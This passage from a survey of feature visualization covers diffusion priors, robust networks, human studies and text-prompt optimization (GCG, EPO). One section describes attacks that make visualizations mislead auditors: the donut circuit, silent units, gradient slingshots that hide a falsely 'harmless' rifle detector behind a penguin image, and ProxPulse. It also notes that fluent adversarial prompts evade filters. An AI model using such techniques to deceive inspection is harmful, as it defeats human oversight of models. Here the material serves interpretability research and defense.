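$$e^{f(x)} \cdot e^{-\lambda R(x)},$$

and the second factor acts as an unstated guess about which images are probable. Total variation, for example, amounts to a belief that the world is smooth.

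They make the guess explicit by using a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into an image in many small steps. At each step, their method, EnergyDPS, predicts the finished image, computes the gradient of the unit's activation on that prediction and nudges the image accordingly. The aim is to draw samples from

$$q_\beta(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta f(x)},$$

where $p$ is the diffusion model's distribution over images and $\beta$ sets how hard the unit pulls. Among all distributions with the same average activation, this one stays closest to $p$, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

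Sampling can show images that activate a feature but that maximizing its activation would miss. For one feature of the image model DINOv3, the samples with the highest activation showed a tennis ball, while those with lower activation showed green, court-like surfaces with line markings.

Zhou and colleagues compared methods on 100 DINOv3 features at average activations of 15.3 to 16.5. On an automatic score of image quality, EnergyDPS averaged 0.58 and MACO 0.42. DiffExplainer, which trains a soft prompt so that a text-to-image model produces pictures that activate the unit, averaged 0.33. With a diffusion model trained only on 70,000 photographs of faces, EnergyDPS fell to 0.48. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a narrow prior can distort the explanation. But EnergyDPS with the face model still scored higher than MACO, which suggests that the score depends at least as much on a polished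 look as on information about the feature.

Another of their experiments shows that a picture can strongly activate a unit even if something else determined most of its content. They added a second goal to the optimization, which was to match the picture to a written description of a great white shark. Across four samples, the match to the description rose from 4.2 to 40.8 and the content changed markedly, while the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7.

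An image's likelihood under a diffusion model also doesn't always match how natural it looks to people. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (Fukiage, 2026) measured the prediction errors of 25 image and video generators, treating low error as a sign that an image is plausible under the model. Raw errors depended mostly on content and complexity, and removing a shadow could lower the error even though it made the scene physically wrong. Between two versions of the same scene, the change in error tracked human judgments of naturalness much better, with correlations of up to 0.84 for faces and 0.64 for lighting. A generative prior may therefore favor simple pictures as well as natural ones.

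A milder option is to use the generator only for the starting image. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* does this for features inside Stable Diffusion 1.5. It first amplifies the feature while the model generates a picture, then starts gradient ascent from that picture. Without this starting image, optimization collapsed into noise for every feature in the calibration runs. The study also chose its penalties by eye, keeping a new setting only if the pictures looked better. For one SAE feature, stronger settings turned a muddy texture into a clean, cable-like shape that agreed with the dataset examples. The agreement is reassuring, but settings chosen by eye will tend to produce good-looking pictures whether or not the unit is responsible.

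### Matching the activations of real photographs

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until its activations inside the network have the same distribution as those for a set of real reference images, instead of maximizing a unit. For each channel, it sorts both sets of activations, pairs them by rank, and reduces the squared differences between pairs. An image covered in fox ears would give an ear-detecting channel too many high values, so the optimizer has to remove the surplus ears.

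VITAL uses random photographs of a class as the references for an output class, and the image patches that activate a unit most as the references for a unit inside the network. For these units, it also weights each activation by its estimated relevance to the unit. Without the weights, the image generated for a beak detector could include grass from behind the birds in the reference patches.

VITAL's pictures are much easier to recognize than MACO's. A ResNet50 network assigned 99.9% of its VITAL pictures to the intended class, compared with 29.4% of its MACO pictures. CLIP, a separate model that matches images to text, identified the correct class for 66.6% of VITAL's pictures, 12.9% of MACO's and 69.1% of real photographs. People also rated VITAL's pictures as clearer.

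Görgün and colleagues avoid generative models because it is unclear what such a model contributes to the image, but their own method raises a similar doubt. It optimizes the image to match statistics taken from photographs of the class, so a good likeness comes partly from the method. This also weakens the argument that optimization separates what causes a unit to respond from what merely appears alongside it. If a unit responds to stripes but the photographs that activate it most all show baseballs, matching those photographs tends to put the ball in the image too. Only the relevance weights counteract this, and they are estimates.

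### Finding out what the constraint contributed

A constraint that is the same for every unit can't explain why their images differ. MACO uses the same average spectrum for every class, so the differences between its shark and its pineapple must come from the network or the random start. Tests with other classifiers confirm that these differences are real. ConvNeXt recognized 96% of the class pictures that MACO made from FlexiViT, compared with 52% for the Fourier method. This reasoning doesn't apply to VITAL, whose references depend on the class, or to *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, whose starting image depends on the feature.

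A more direct test is to optimize images for the same unit under different constraints. If a wing appears with a smoothness penalty, with a fixed spectrum and with a diffusion model, it probably reflects what the unit responds to. A background that appears only with the diffusion model probably comes from that model. The swap to the face-only model was a step toward this test, but a quality score can't show whether the two sets of images shared a concept.

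Comparing an optimized image with its starting point can be informative in the same way. For one Stable Diffusion feature, optimization produced a human figure at two stages of the denoising process, with activations of up to 6.7. At a third stage, it produced a plain image much like the starting picture, with an activation of only 1.8, so we can learn little about the feature from that image.

Researchers can also keep the constraint and replace the network with one whose weights are random. If the pictures remain just as convincing, the constraint is responsible for them. *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances* made a similar comparison for a network pretrained without labels, and judged its units more meaningful than randomized ones. The test would reveal more about generative priors, which can produce a convincing picture regardless of the unit.

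### Networks that need no constraint

The noise could be a failure of gradient ascent or a true record of what the network responds to. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, provide the best evidence on this by keeping the method and changing the network. They trained ResNet-50 networks in the usual way and also adversarially, which means minimizing the error on the worst small alteration $\delta$ of each training image:

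$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}_\theta(x+\delta,\, y) \Big].$$

They then ran gradient ascent on units in the last layer before the output, with no penalties, transformations or priors. With the standard network, the resulting image usually looked meaningless or much like the starting image. With the robust network, the images had recognizable features, and a given unit produced the same concept whether the ascent started from noise or from different photographs. The concepts also appeared in the test photographs that activated each unit most, so they were not products of the optimization.

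A second experiment started from one photograph and adjusted it until the network's last-layer activations matched those produced by another photograph. With the standard network, the adjusted image still looked like the first photograph, but with the robust network it came to resemble the second, even when the second photograph belonged to a class that was not in the network's training data.

Gradient ascent can therefore produce readable pictures on its own. Both networks had the same design, so layers that shrink the image can't fully explain the noise, and much of it must come from what standard training teaches a network. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' finding about predictive patterns that people can't see, and suggests that the noisy picture is more faithful to the network.

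Engstrom and colleagues also describe robust training as a prior, which pushes the network towards features that survive changes people would ignore. But this prior shapes the network itself, so the pictures look natural without further correction. However, the pictures describe only the robust network. They can't explain a standard network already in use, because the two networks have learned to rely on different features.

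## Testing optimized images against natural ones

A picture's clarity depends on the constraint used to produce it and on how the network was trained, so clarity alone doesn't show that the picture explains anything. Researchers have tested visualizations more directly in two ways. They have fed the picture back into the network to see whether it activates the same units as photographs do, and they have shown it to people and asked them to predict how the visualized unit will respond to photographs.

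### Following the picture through the network

Geirhos and colleagues traced visualizations through Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet). They chose units in the last layer because each stands for one known class. A good visualization of the airplane unit, for example, should contain wings and therefore activate the same wing detectors in earlier layers as photographs of airplanes do.

They drew ten classes at random and made ten visualizations for each. In every layer, they compared the activations from pairs of images using Spearman's rank correlation. This is 1 if both images put the layer's activations in the same order from highest to lowest, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Let $\rho_{same}$ be the average correlation between two photographs of the same class, $\rho_{diff}$ the average between photographs of different classes, and $\rho_{vis}$ the average between a photograph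 and a visualization of the same class. The scaled score for a layer is

$$s = \frac{\rho_{vis} - \rho_{diff}}{\rho_{same} - \rho_{diff}}.$$

A visualization scores 1 if it is as similar to photographs of its class as those photographs are to each other, and 0 if it is no more similar to them than photographs of some other class are.

The score stays near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rises only in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same result. Low scores in the earliest layers would matter little, since a useful picture could differ from a photograph in its colors and edges. But the low scores continue into the middle of the network, where a cat picture should share features such as paws with photographs of cats.

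The score is least reliable where the two baselines are close together, because a small difference in correlation there produces a large difference in the score. Geirhos and colleagues left out the few layers where the baselines differed by less than 0.01 and smoothed the curve over seven layers at a time. They computed only a sample of the comparisons, since the full set would have taken about 1,800 years.

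A reviewer asked whether visualizations score low only because they are unlike the photographs the network learned from. The researchers recomputed the baselines with two other sets of photographs. ImageNet-V2 contains new pictures of the same classes, on which standard networks lose about 10 to 15% of their accuracy. NINCO contains only objects that belong to none of the ImageNet classes. In both sets, photographs of the same class were much more similar to each other than visualizations were to ImageNet photographs of their class, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change of subject or source therefore doesn't explain the low scores, though visualizations may lie much further from the training data than NINCO does.

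In the last third of the network, similarity rises, and a picture optimized for a class activates many of the same units as photographs of that class. Defenders of the pictures can cite this, but some of the similarity follows from the optimization itself, because raising the class unit's activation meant raising the activations that feed it. Geirhos and colleagues add that similar activations late in the network can still come from different paths.

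The check therefore counts against an ordinary-use claim about the early and middle layers. It is weaker evidence against a selectivity claim, because two inputs can activate the same unit through different paths in the network. It also covers only one network and the images that one method produced for output classes.

Passing the check wouldn't prove much either. Geirhos and colleagues imagine a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass, with a unit that responds only to the grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass, though the cow is irrelevant to the unit. Pictures from VITAL would probably score well too, but partly because VITAL optimizes them to match the activations of real photographs.

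### Circuits built to mislead

In an ordinary network, the two paths differ but partly converge. Geirhos and colleagues also built networks in which the paths are completely separate. Their donut circuit, described earlier, has six units. Unit $F$ is the network's existing feather detector, and unit $D$ is its existing donut detector. Unit $E$ is a small added classifier that looks at the input image and outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a visualization. Units $B$ and $C$ act as gates, and unit $A$ is the one that the user will visualize. With $k$ as a number larger than any activation, the circuit computes

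$$B = \max(0,\; D - kE), \qquad C = \max(0,\; F - k(1-E)), \qquad A = B + C.$$

| Input | $E$ | $B$ | $C$ | $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 1 | 0 | $F$ | $F$ |
| Visualization | 0 | $D$ | 0 | $D$ |

Gradient ascent starts from noise, which $E$ does not classify as a photograph. Unit $C$ then stays at zero, so the gradient reaches the image only through the donut detector. Each step makes the image more like a donut, but no step makes it enough like a photograph to change $E$'s output.

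The trick depends on $E$, which the researchers trained on 1.28 million photographs and 472,500 snapshots from optimization runs. It classified 99.49% of new images correctly, including visualizations of units that had not been in its training set. The researchers then gave every output unit a copy of the circuit and shifted the pictures by 100 places, so that each unit displayed the picture of a different class. Top-1 accuracy, the share of ImageNet photographs for which the network's highest-scoring class is correct, fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Replacing $D$ with a filter that stores a picture gave one unit a visualization resembling the Mona Lisa.

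Small changes to the visualization method don't prevent detection. Pictures made without the random shifts and rotations look quite different, but $E$ detected them just as accurately. Robust training makes pictures readable without constraints, but it doesn't prevent detection either. The same classifier distinguished a robust ResNet-50's pictures from photographs with 99.19% accuracy.

Another method, which uses "silent units", needs no classifier. The researchers add a term to a layer's normal output $y$,

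$$\bar{y} = y + \max\big(0,\; \mathrm{Conv}(x, \bar{\Theta}) + b\big),$$

where $\mathrm{Conv}$ applies a filter across the layer's input $x$. The filter $\bar{\Theta}$ mixes the unit's original filter with an unrelated pattern, and $b$ is negative enough to keep the added term at zero for every photograph tested. Visualizations usually drive a unit far higher than any photograph does. As the optimizer climbs, it passes this threshold, the added term switches on, and the unrelated pattern takes over the picture.

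In a standard ResNet-50, this gave all 512 units of one layer nearly identical visualizations without changing accuracy. In a robust ResNet-50, some photographs activate units more strongly than the visualizations do. The researchers therefore had to lower the threshold to the 99th percentile of photograph activations, which reduced accuracy from 63.9% to 63.8%.

The donut circuit and silent units are both added parts that someone inspecting the architecture could find. In the donut circuit, the visualizations of the original feather and donut detectors also remain accurate.

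### Changing the picture without changing the architecture

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing network a little further, can achieve the same effect without adding anything. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, use the fact that gradient ascent usually starts from a known kind of noise. They reshape the unit's activation along the path from that noise to a target image $q^t$, so that the gradient at any point $q$ on the path is $\gamma(q^t - q)$ and points straight at the target. With step size $\epsilon$, one step of gradient ascent gives

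$$q_{i+1} = q_i + \epsilon\gamma\,(q^t - q_i), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \lVert q_{i+1} - q^t \rVert = (1-\epsilon\gamma)\,\lVert q_i - q^t \rVert.$$

If $\epsilon\gamma = 0.1$, each step removes a tenth of the remaining distance, and after 50 steps about 0.5% of the original distance is left. The proof covers plain gradient ascent, but the attack also worked in experiments with random transformations. Photographs lie off the optimization path, and a second term in the training objective keeps the network's activations on them close to their original values.

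The two terms compete. In one experiment, Bareeva and colleagues tried to make the visualization of ResNet-50's "wolf spider" unit show a Dalmatian holding a tennis ball. The table shows some of their results. CLIP similarity measures how closely the visualization matches the target image.

| Weight on preserving the original activations | Accuracy on ImageNet | CLIP similarity to the target |
|---|---|---|
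| Original network | 76.1% | 0.53 |
| 0.90 | 76.1% | 0.53 |
| 0.64 | 75.1% | 0.69 |
| 0.50 | 71.5% | 0.72 |
| 0.30 | 52.1% | 0.65 |
| 0.05 | 0.2% | 0.54 |

Most of the achievable effect came with a loss of one percentage point in accuracy. The resulting picture had the Dalmatian's eyes and fur pattern and the green of the ball, though it was not a copy of the target photograph. The unit still separated wolf spiders from other images perfectly. Stronger manipulation damaged the network and eventually made the picture less like the target as well.

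To show what an attacker could hide, Bareeva and colleagues trained a weapon detector on top of CLIP and deliberately labeled assault rifles as harmless. In the unaltered model, visualizing the relevant direction shows a rifle, which could help an auditor find the false label. After the attack alters the model, visualizing the same direction shows a penguin. The direction still detects assault rifles perfectly, and the model still classifies them all as harmless. The model's accuracy on other weapons fell only from 99.3% to 98.0%.

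One weakness of the attack is that it preserves activations on photographs, so the photographs that activate the unit most should stay much the same. For the rifle direction, roughly 90 of the top 100 images were the same before and after the attack, and none showed a penguin. For the spider unit, roughly 70 were the same, and the only Dalmatian was in first place. An auditor can notice the problem without the original network, because an optimized image of a penguin would be suspicious when the top photographs show rifles.

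This defense assumes that the attacker has left the dataset examples alone. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) replaced them by fine-tuning AlexNet, an older image classifier, so that the ten photographs that had most activated each channel in a layer no longer did. In another version, they pushed photographs of goldfish into the top ten of many channels. Accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. The optimized images barely changed, and one still suggested a cat detector although most of the channel's top photographs were now goldfish. A mismatch between the optimized images and the top photographs is therefore a warning, but the auditor can't tell from it which to believe.

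The same method can hide a bias. The researchers took 200 neurons related to people and reduced the difference between their activations for men and women. The photographs that activated these neurons most became more balanced, but the network's predictions remained almost as unequal as before.

*From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky, 2024) describes ProxPulse, a later attack that also removes the mismatch between optimized images and top photographs. The attacker chooses two target photographs and fine-tunes the network until every image in a small neighborhood of each target strongly activates all the channels in a layer. Gradient ascent then ends in one of these neighborhoods, and the dataset search finds photographs like the targets. After the attack, most channels in the layer had the same top photographs and nearly the same optimized image,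 but AlexNet's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

Comparing optimized images with dataset examples is therefore an incomplete defense, though a layer whose channels all look alike would make most auditors suspicious. A broader sample of photographs can reveal more. In AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, the ranking of photographs by how strongly they activated a channel stayed largely the same, with an average rank correlation of 0.75. An auditor who looked beyond the top few photographs would still see most of the old behavior. In the fourth layer the correlation was −0.28, so the new pictures at least partly reflected a real change in what the channels respond to.

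Nanfack and colleagues found another way to expose ProxPulse. They scored the small filters feeding a channel by how much each contributed to its activation and removed the least important ones. When they kept only 30% of AlexNet's weights, the original visualization of one attacked channel returned, which suggests that the attack added only a minor component. They then designed a second attack, CircuitBreaker, which lowers the scores of the most important filters so that the pruned circuit is misleading too. CircuitBreaker was less successful when they attacked several circuits at once while trying to preserve accuracy.

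Only someone who can alter the network can carry out these attacks. They matter most in an audit, where a company may have a reason to hide a feature from a regulator. Evidence about ordinary networks has to come from other tests, such as the layer-by-layer comparison or studies of whether the pictures are useful to people.

### Asking people to predict a unit's response

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) measured how well people could predict a unit's response from example images. For a channel in Inception-V1, a participant saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The 18 example images were either optimized with the method in *Feature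 Visualization* or taken from ImageNet.

Ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with optimized images and 92% of the time with natural ones. They were also more confident with natural images and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. The study had included natural images only as a simple baseline.

A second experiment with 23 people gave a larger gap, 72% for optimized images against 91% for natural ones. Showing only one strongly activating image, as many publications do, lowered the scores to 64% and 73%. Experts did no better than lay people. Channels chosen because their pictures looked easy to interpret gave slightly higher scores than random ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

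People who saw no examples scored close to chance, so the optimized images clearly contain useful information. But the test was easy, because its photographs came from the two extremes of activation. It may also favor natural images, which resemble the photographs that participants had to judge. Borowski and colleagues reply that the goal is to explain how a network responds to natural inputs.

A better objection in defense of optimized images is that the test doesn't require participants to distinguish features that appear together, which is where optimization should help. For example, a participant who sees nine photographs of baseballs can choose a tenth baseball without knowing whether the channel responds to the ball or its stitching.

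In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could predict how covering part of an image affects a channel's activation. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. In one copy, the square was placed where it lowered the activation most, and in the other, where it lowered the activation least. Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the channel more. For example, someone who knows that the channel responds to a dog's eyes should choose the copy in which the eyes are visible.

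The researchers recruited 50 online participants for each of five conditions. Participants saw nine optimized images, nine natural ones, a mixture of both, natural images blurred everywhere except in the most important region, or no examples. People who saw no examples already scored 60%, perhaps because a square that hides the main object is often the more damaging one. Optimized images raised the score to about 67%, and the other kinds of examples raised it to 66 to 67%. The two lead researchers took the test themselves and also found no clear advantage for optimized images.

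| Test | Optimized images | Natural images | No examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two photographs, 10 people | 82% | 92% | near 50% |
| Same test, 23 people | 72% | 91% | not tested |
| Same test, one example image, 23 people | 64% | 73% | not tested |
| Choose between two covered copies | 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

Optimized images therefore caught up with natural ones on the task that should suit them best, but did no better. This is evidence against the claim that optimized images give people a special understanding of causes. It doesn't prove that the two kinds of image contain the same information, because the difficulty of the task may have limited every score. Even the blurred photographs, which showed directly which region mattered, did no better than the rest.

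Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found in *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) that units in larger vision models, or in models trained on more data, were no easier for people to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues used that study's scores for 84 Inception-V1 units to test their theory's prediction that simpler functions should be easier to understand from a visualization. They started gradient ascent from photographs and measured how much the gradient changed direction over the first steps. Units whose gradients changed direction less were easier for people to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36. They call the evidence preliminary because a measure of how straight the whole path was showed no relationship to interpretability.

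Better pictures might still help. In the first of two studies of VITAL, Görgün and colleagues asked 58 people to rate how well pictures matched a class name or a set of photographs, and to describe some pictures in their own words. People rated VITAL's pictures higher than those from competing methods, and their descriptions of VITAL's pictures were closer to the correct class. The descriptions are more convincing than the ratings because participants did not know the correct class in advance.

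The second study followed the protocol of Zimmermann and colleagues with 42 people and a ResNet-50. For nine units inside the network, participants were correct 95.2% of the time with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with the older Fourier method. VITAL's lead is encouraging, but nine units is a small sample, and the questions must have been much easier than in the original experiment, where participants scored only 67% with images from essentially the same Fourier method. Most importantly, Görgün and colleagues report no scores for natural images, so the study can't show whether VITAL beats that baseline, which earlier optimized images failed to do.

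### How natural images can mislead too

The success of natural images in these experiments doesn't show that they can safely replace optimized ones. Borowski and colleagues took both the example images and the test photographs from ImageNet. If a pattern and its usual background occur together throughout the dataset, a participant who has learned to look for the background will still choose correctly. The score would fall only on photographs where one appears without the other.

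In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues collected the sentences that most activated a given neuron in the language model BERT. Within one dataset, these sentences often shared an obvious theme, which made the neuron look like a detector for a single concept. In a different dataset, the top sentences for the same neuron could share a different theme. The same happened with directions that combine many neurons.

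They traced the illusion partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow part of the language. If a neuron responds to something complicated, the closest matches in one dataset may all be about sports, for example, simply because that dataset has many sentences about sports. This can happen even if no one has tampered with the model. They advise testing any interpretation on several datasets. An optimized input can help by suggesting patterns that none of those datasets contains.

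## Searching for text that drives a unit

An optimized text can show what a unit in a language model responds to even when no dataset contains a good example. Such a text is harder to find than an image, because gradient ascent on an image always produces another image, while on text it produces vectors that match no words. Replacing those vectors with the nearest words removes most of the activation.

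### Gradient ascent on embeddings

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, found this problem in a small model trained on 566,435 image captions. One part of the model predicted the next word of a caption, and another predicted visual features of the scene. Gradient ascent on the input embeddings gave vectors whose average cosine similarity to the nearest word was only 0.24. Projection, which replaced each vector with its nearest word, produced phrases that did worse than the best phrases found by searching a corpus.

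The drop in activation from optimized vectors to real words is easiest to see in BERT. Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, sampled 924 neurons and optimized one input vector for each. They also tried every word in the vocabulary in the same position. The optimized vectors reached an average activation of 42.5, while the best real word for each neuron averaged 1.28, about 3% as much. The optimized vectors were only 1.3 times as long as the word embeddings, so length explains little of the gap.

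Projection would not have found even these best words for 99.7% of the neurons, because the word nearest to the optimized vector was not the word that activated the neuron most. The average similarity between an optimized vector and its nearest word was only 0.124. By comparison, the similarity between "sofa" and "unit" is 0.15, and between "sofa" and "couch" it is 0.67. For one neuron, the nearest words were "swollen", "triassic" and "skate".

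Baeumel and colleagues conclude that explaining a neuron by its best word is unfaithful, because that word produces so little of the possible activation. This conclusion goes too far if the goal is to understand how BERT handles text. BERT normally receives only the embeddings of real tokens, so an activation of 42 may never occur in ordinary use. The experiment also tested words one at a time, and a neuron may need a whole phrase to activate strongly. The experiment does show that some vectors activate these neurons far more than any single word does, and that the word nearest to such a vector describes it poorly.

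One way to stay closer to real words is to optimize a mixture of them. In Poerner and colleagues' best method, each position holds a weighted average of all the word embeddings. The weights are

$$p' = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\log p + g}{\tau}\right),$$

where $p$ is the distribution over words that the optimizer adjusts, $g$ is random noise and $\tau$ is a temperature. At a high temperature, many words share the weight. As the temperature falls, nearly all of it moves to one word, so little changes when that word finally replaces the mixture. This is called the Gumbel-softmax trick.

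For one neuron in the visual part of the model, the best phrase in the corpus was "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", with an activation of 48.44. The optimizer found "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas", which reached 64.46 (the misspelling is in the model's vocabulary). The optimized phrases for visual neurons rarely contained words such as "a" or "and", which suggests that these words don't affect the neurons. A corpus search couldn't show this, because real captions are full of such words. For a neuron in the language part that predicts "umbrella", the optimizer produced "campbell lawn raincoat under an", which keeps the grammar that matters for the prediction.

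The trick was much less reliable on BERT. In *What does BERT dream of?*, Bäuerle and Wexler started from sentences that already activated a neuron strongly, but often ended with a lower activation. In one of the successful runs, the activation rose only from 0.0436 to 0.0570.

They found two likely causes. For one neuron, "hands" was the most activating word in one position, but the optimizer gave it almost no weight early on. As the temperature fell, the choice narrowed to the word fragments "pile", "gas" and "gles", none of which activated the neuron much. Another neuron responded strongly to "for" but not to the words with the most similar embeddings. Gradient ascent works poorly in such a case because nearby embeddings don't indicate that the right word is close.

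### Searching over real tokens

To shortlist replacement tokens by gradient, more recent methods write each token as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in that token's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the embedding table gives the same embedding as looking the token up, but the multiplication has a gradient. If $w_v$ is the embedding of token $v$ and $e_i$ is the embedding now at position $i$, then

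$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{i,v}} = w_v \cdot \nabla_{e_i} f, \qquad \Delta f \approx (w_v - e_i) \cdot \nabla_{e_i} f,$$

where $\Delta f$ is the estimated change in the unit's activation if $v$ replaces the current token. A single backward pass through the network therefore scores every possible replacement at every position. For a 12-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000, that is 600,000 replacements.

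The estimate assumes that the activation changes linearly between two embeddings. It often doesn't, so the search has to run the model on the promising replacements to see which work. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023 to attack chat models, repeats this cycle and keeps the best prompt each time. It usually produces unreadable strings because its objective doesn't favor ordinary text.

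Thompson and colleagues extended GCG into Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), which also rewards fluency. For a prompt $t$, EPO maximizes

$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \lambda\, C(t),$$

where $C$ is the prompt's cross-entropy and $\lambda$ sets how much fluency counts. The best value of $\lambda$ differs between units, so EPO uses several at once. In the main experiments on Pythia-12B, it worked as follows.

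1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens, and choose eight values of $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 10.
2. For each prompt, use the gradient of $L_\lambda$ to shortlist 512 replacement tokens at each position.
3. Make 32 copies of each prompt. In each copy, choose a position at random and put in a random token from its shortlist.
4. Run the model on all 256 copies. For each value of $\lambda$, keep the copy with the highest $L_\lambda$. The same copy can win for several values.
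5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds, pick a random $\lambda$ between 0.667 and 6, keep only the prompt that scores best for it, and rebuild the population from that prompt.

The restarts are there because both GCG and EPO often get stuck on prompts that no single replacement can improve. Discarding most of the population worsens the results at first, but within about ten rounds they are typically much better at every level of fluency. A full run takes about 200 seconds on one graphics processor.

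EPO returns a Pareto frontier of prompts, a set in which no prompt is worse than another on both activation and fluency. The table shows part of the frontier from the search for text that makes "dog" the next token. The logit difference is the model's raw score for "dog" minus its score for the most likely alternative. The exponential of this difference is how many times as probable "dog" is as that alternative.

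| Prompt | Perplexity | Logit difference | "dog" compared with the best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a | 72 | −1.58 | 0.2 times as probable |
| animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your | 91 | 0.97 | 2.6 times |
| canine not running is shown by 1. >The | 208 | 3.24 | 26 times |
| canine not running="{{ shown standing1. > The | 6,718 | 4.57 | 97 times |
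| canine reading Bh triv (…) The | 18,840 | 4.62 | 101 times |

Changing "a" to "your" is enough to make "dog" the most likely next token. Near the other end of the frontier, perplexity almost triples for a negligible gain. The researchers also had to forbid tokens containing "dog", because the optimizer otherwise often repeated the word.

### The "example" neuron

Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on L10.N5, neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B. The prompts that activated it most strongly nearly all contained a phrase that introduces an example. The prompt "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example" produced an activation of 7.3 and was as fluent as ordinary text. The neuron also responded to "i.e.", "eg" and the Spanish "ejemplo".

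Some of the most informative prompts contained mistakes. The neuron responded strongly to "exmaple" and "Exsample", so it does not depend on the exact spelling. It also responded to combinations of phrases such as "ie example, if" and "for EX'd example". Thompson and colleagues infer that it responds to several phrases and becomes more active when more than one is present. Searching real text would be unlikely to suggest this, because people rarely write two such phrases in a row.

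But these prompts explain only the neuron's strongest activations. Many unrelated prompts produced activations of up to about 5, and the neuron responded mainly to examples only above that level. Someone who read only the best prompts would predict the neuron's strong responses well but its weaker ones badly.

The highest activation also varied widely between runs, from 2.4 to 10.2, and from 0 to 8.6 among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5. Someone who had done only the worst run would have reached an activation of just 2.4, a level at which the neuron responds to many other things, and might have missed its link to examples. A single optimized text is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many runs the researchers did and whether the runs gave similar results.

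Not every neuron was this easy to interpret. For neuron 1000 in layer 3, even the prompts with the highest activations seemed unrelated. Some contained words for components, such as "modules" and "subsystem", and others contained list numbers. The word "depending" also had a strong effect.

To find which tokens in a prompt mattered, Thompson and colleagues tried 32 other tokens at each position and recorded how far the activation fell. If every replacement lowers it sharply, the neuron needs that exact token. If some replacements make no difference, the original token may be there only to make the text fluent. With optimized images, it can be similarly unclear whether a detail comes from the unit or from the constraint.

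EPO's advantage over dataset search depends on how fluent its prompts must be. For L10.N5, EPO's prompts with a cross-entropy of about 4 had activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the 64 most activating examples in 500 million tokens of the Pile. For random directions in the model's activations, however, a scan of 100 million tokens did slightly better than EPO's prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, and EPO did clearly better only when it could use less fluent text.

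### The case for fluency

Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, give several reasons to prefer fluent prompts. Fluent prompts are more likely to occur when people use the model and harder for a filter to detect. The researchers also expect them to reveal more about the model's mechanisms and to represent patterns that generalize. The first two reasons matter most when searching for dangerous inputs. The other two directly concern interpretation, but the benchmark does not test them.

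It tests how strongly each method can activate a unit with reasonably fluent text. The units were 205 SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. A latent is one entry in the SAE's list of activations, so it measures how strongly one dictionary direction is present. Earlier work applied EPO to SAE latents and produced moderately interpretable prompts.

Graham and colleagues also built two variants of EPO that can change several tokens at once. EPO-Assist periodically gives the current prompts to GPT-4o and asks for new versions. EPO-Inpainting freezes the tokens that activate the latent most, plus a random selection of the others, and has a second language model fill in the rest. EPO-Inpainting beat plain EPO on 60% of the latents, and EPO-Assist beat it on 57%.

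All three versions beat the strongest dataset example on about 95 to 97% of the latents. They also beat GPT-4o on at least 97%, though GPT-4o had seen dataset examples and a written description of each latent. One latent with a misleading description mostly responded to the number "1", which the EPO methods found and GPT-4o did not. The dataset examples suggested that another latent responded to recent celebrities, but the optimized prompts activated it more strongly with famous people from the past.

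These comparisons used only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. The upper limit is loose, since it corresponds to a perplexity of about 8,100. If Pythia's scores are a fair guide, the "dog" prompt containing stray brackets would have passed. Human ratings of a small set of texts correlated closely with cross-entropy (0.94), so the measure can rank texts by fluency even if the cutoff allows some odd ones.

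Fluency also doesn't ensure that a prompt works for the expected reason. One task was to find a sentence that would make the model describe a politician's healthcare plan in a story as "rash" rather than "sound". EPO produced "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache", which makes "rash" likely by suggesting a skin condition. The prompt shows that the model connects "rash" with illness, but not what leads it to describe a plan as hasty.

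### The case against a fluency penalty

*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) questions whether fluency helps when the goal is to understand a chosen latent. An attacker needs fluent text to get past filters, but a researcher has no filters to get past. Fluency may also help an attacker rule out odd solutions, because an attack can succeed in many ways. A search for a latent already specifies what has to activate.

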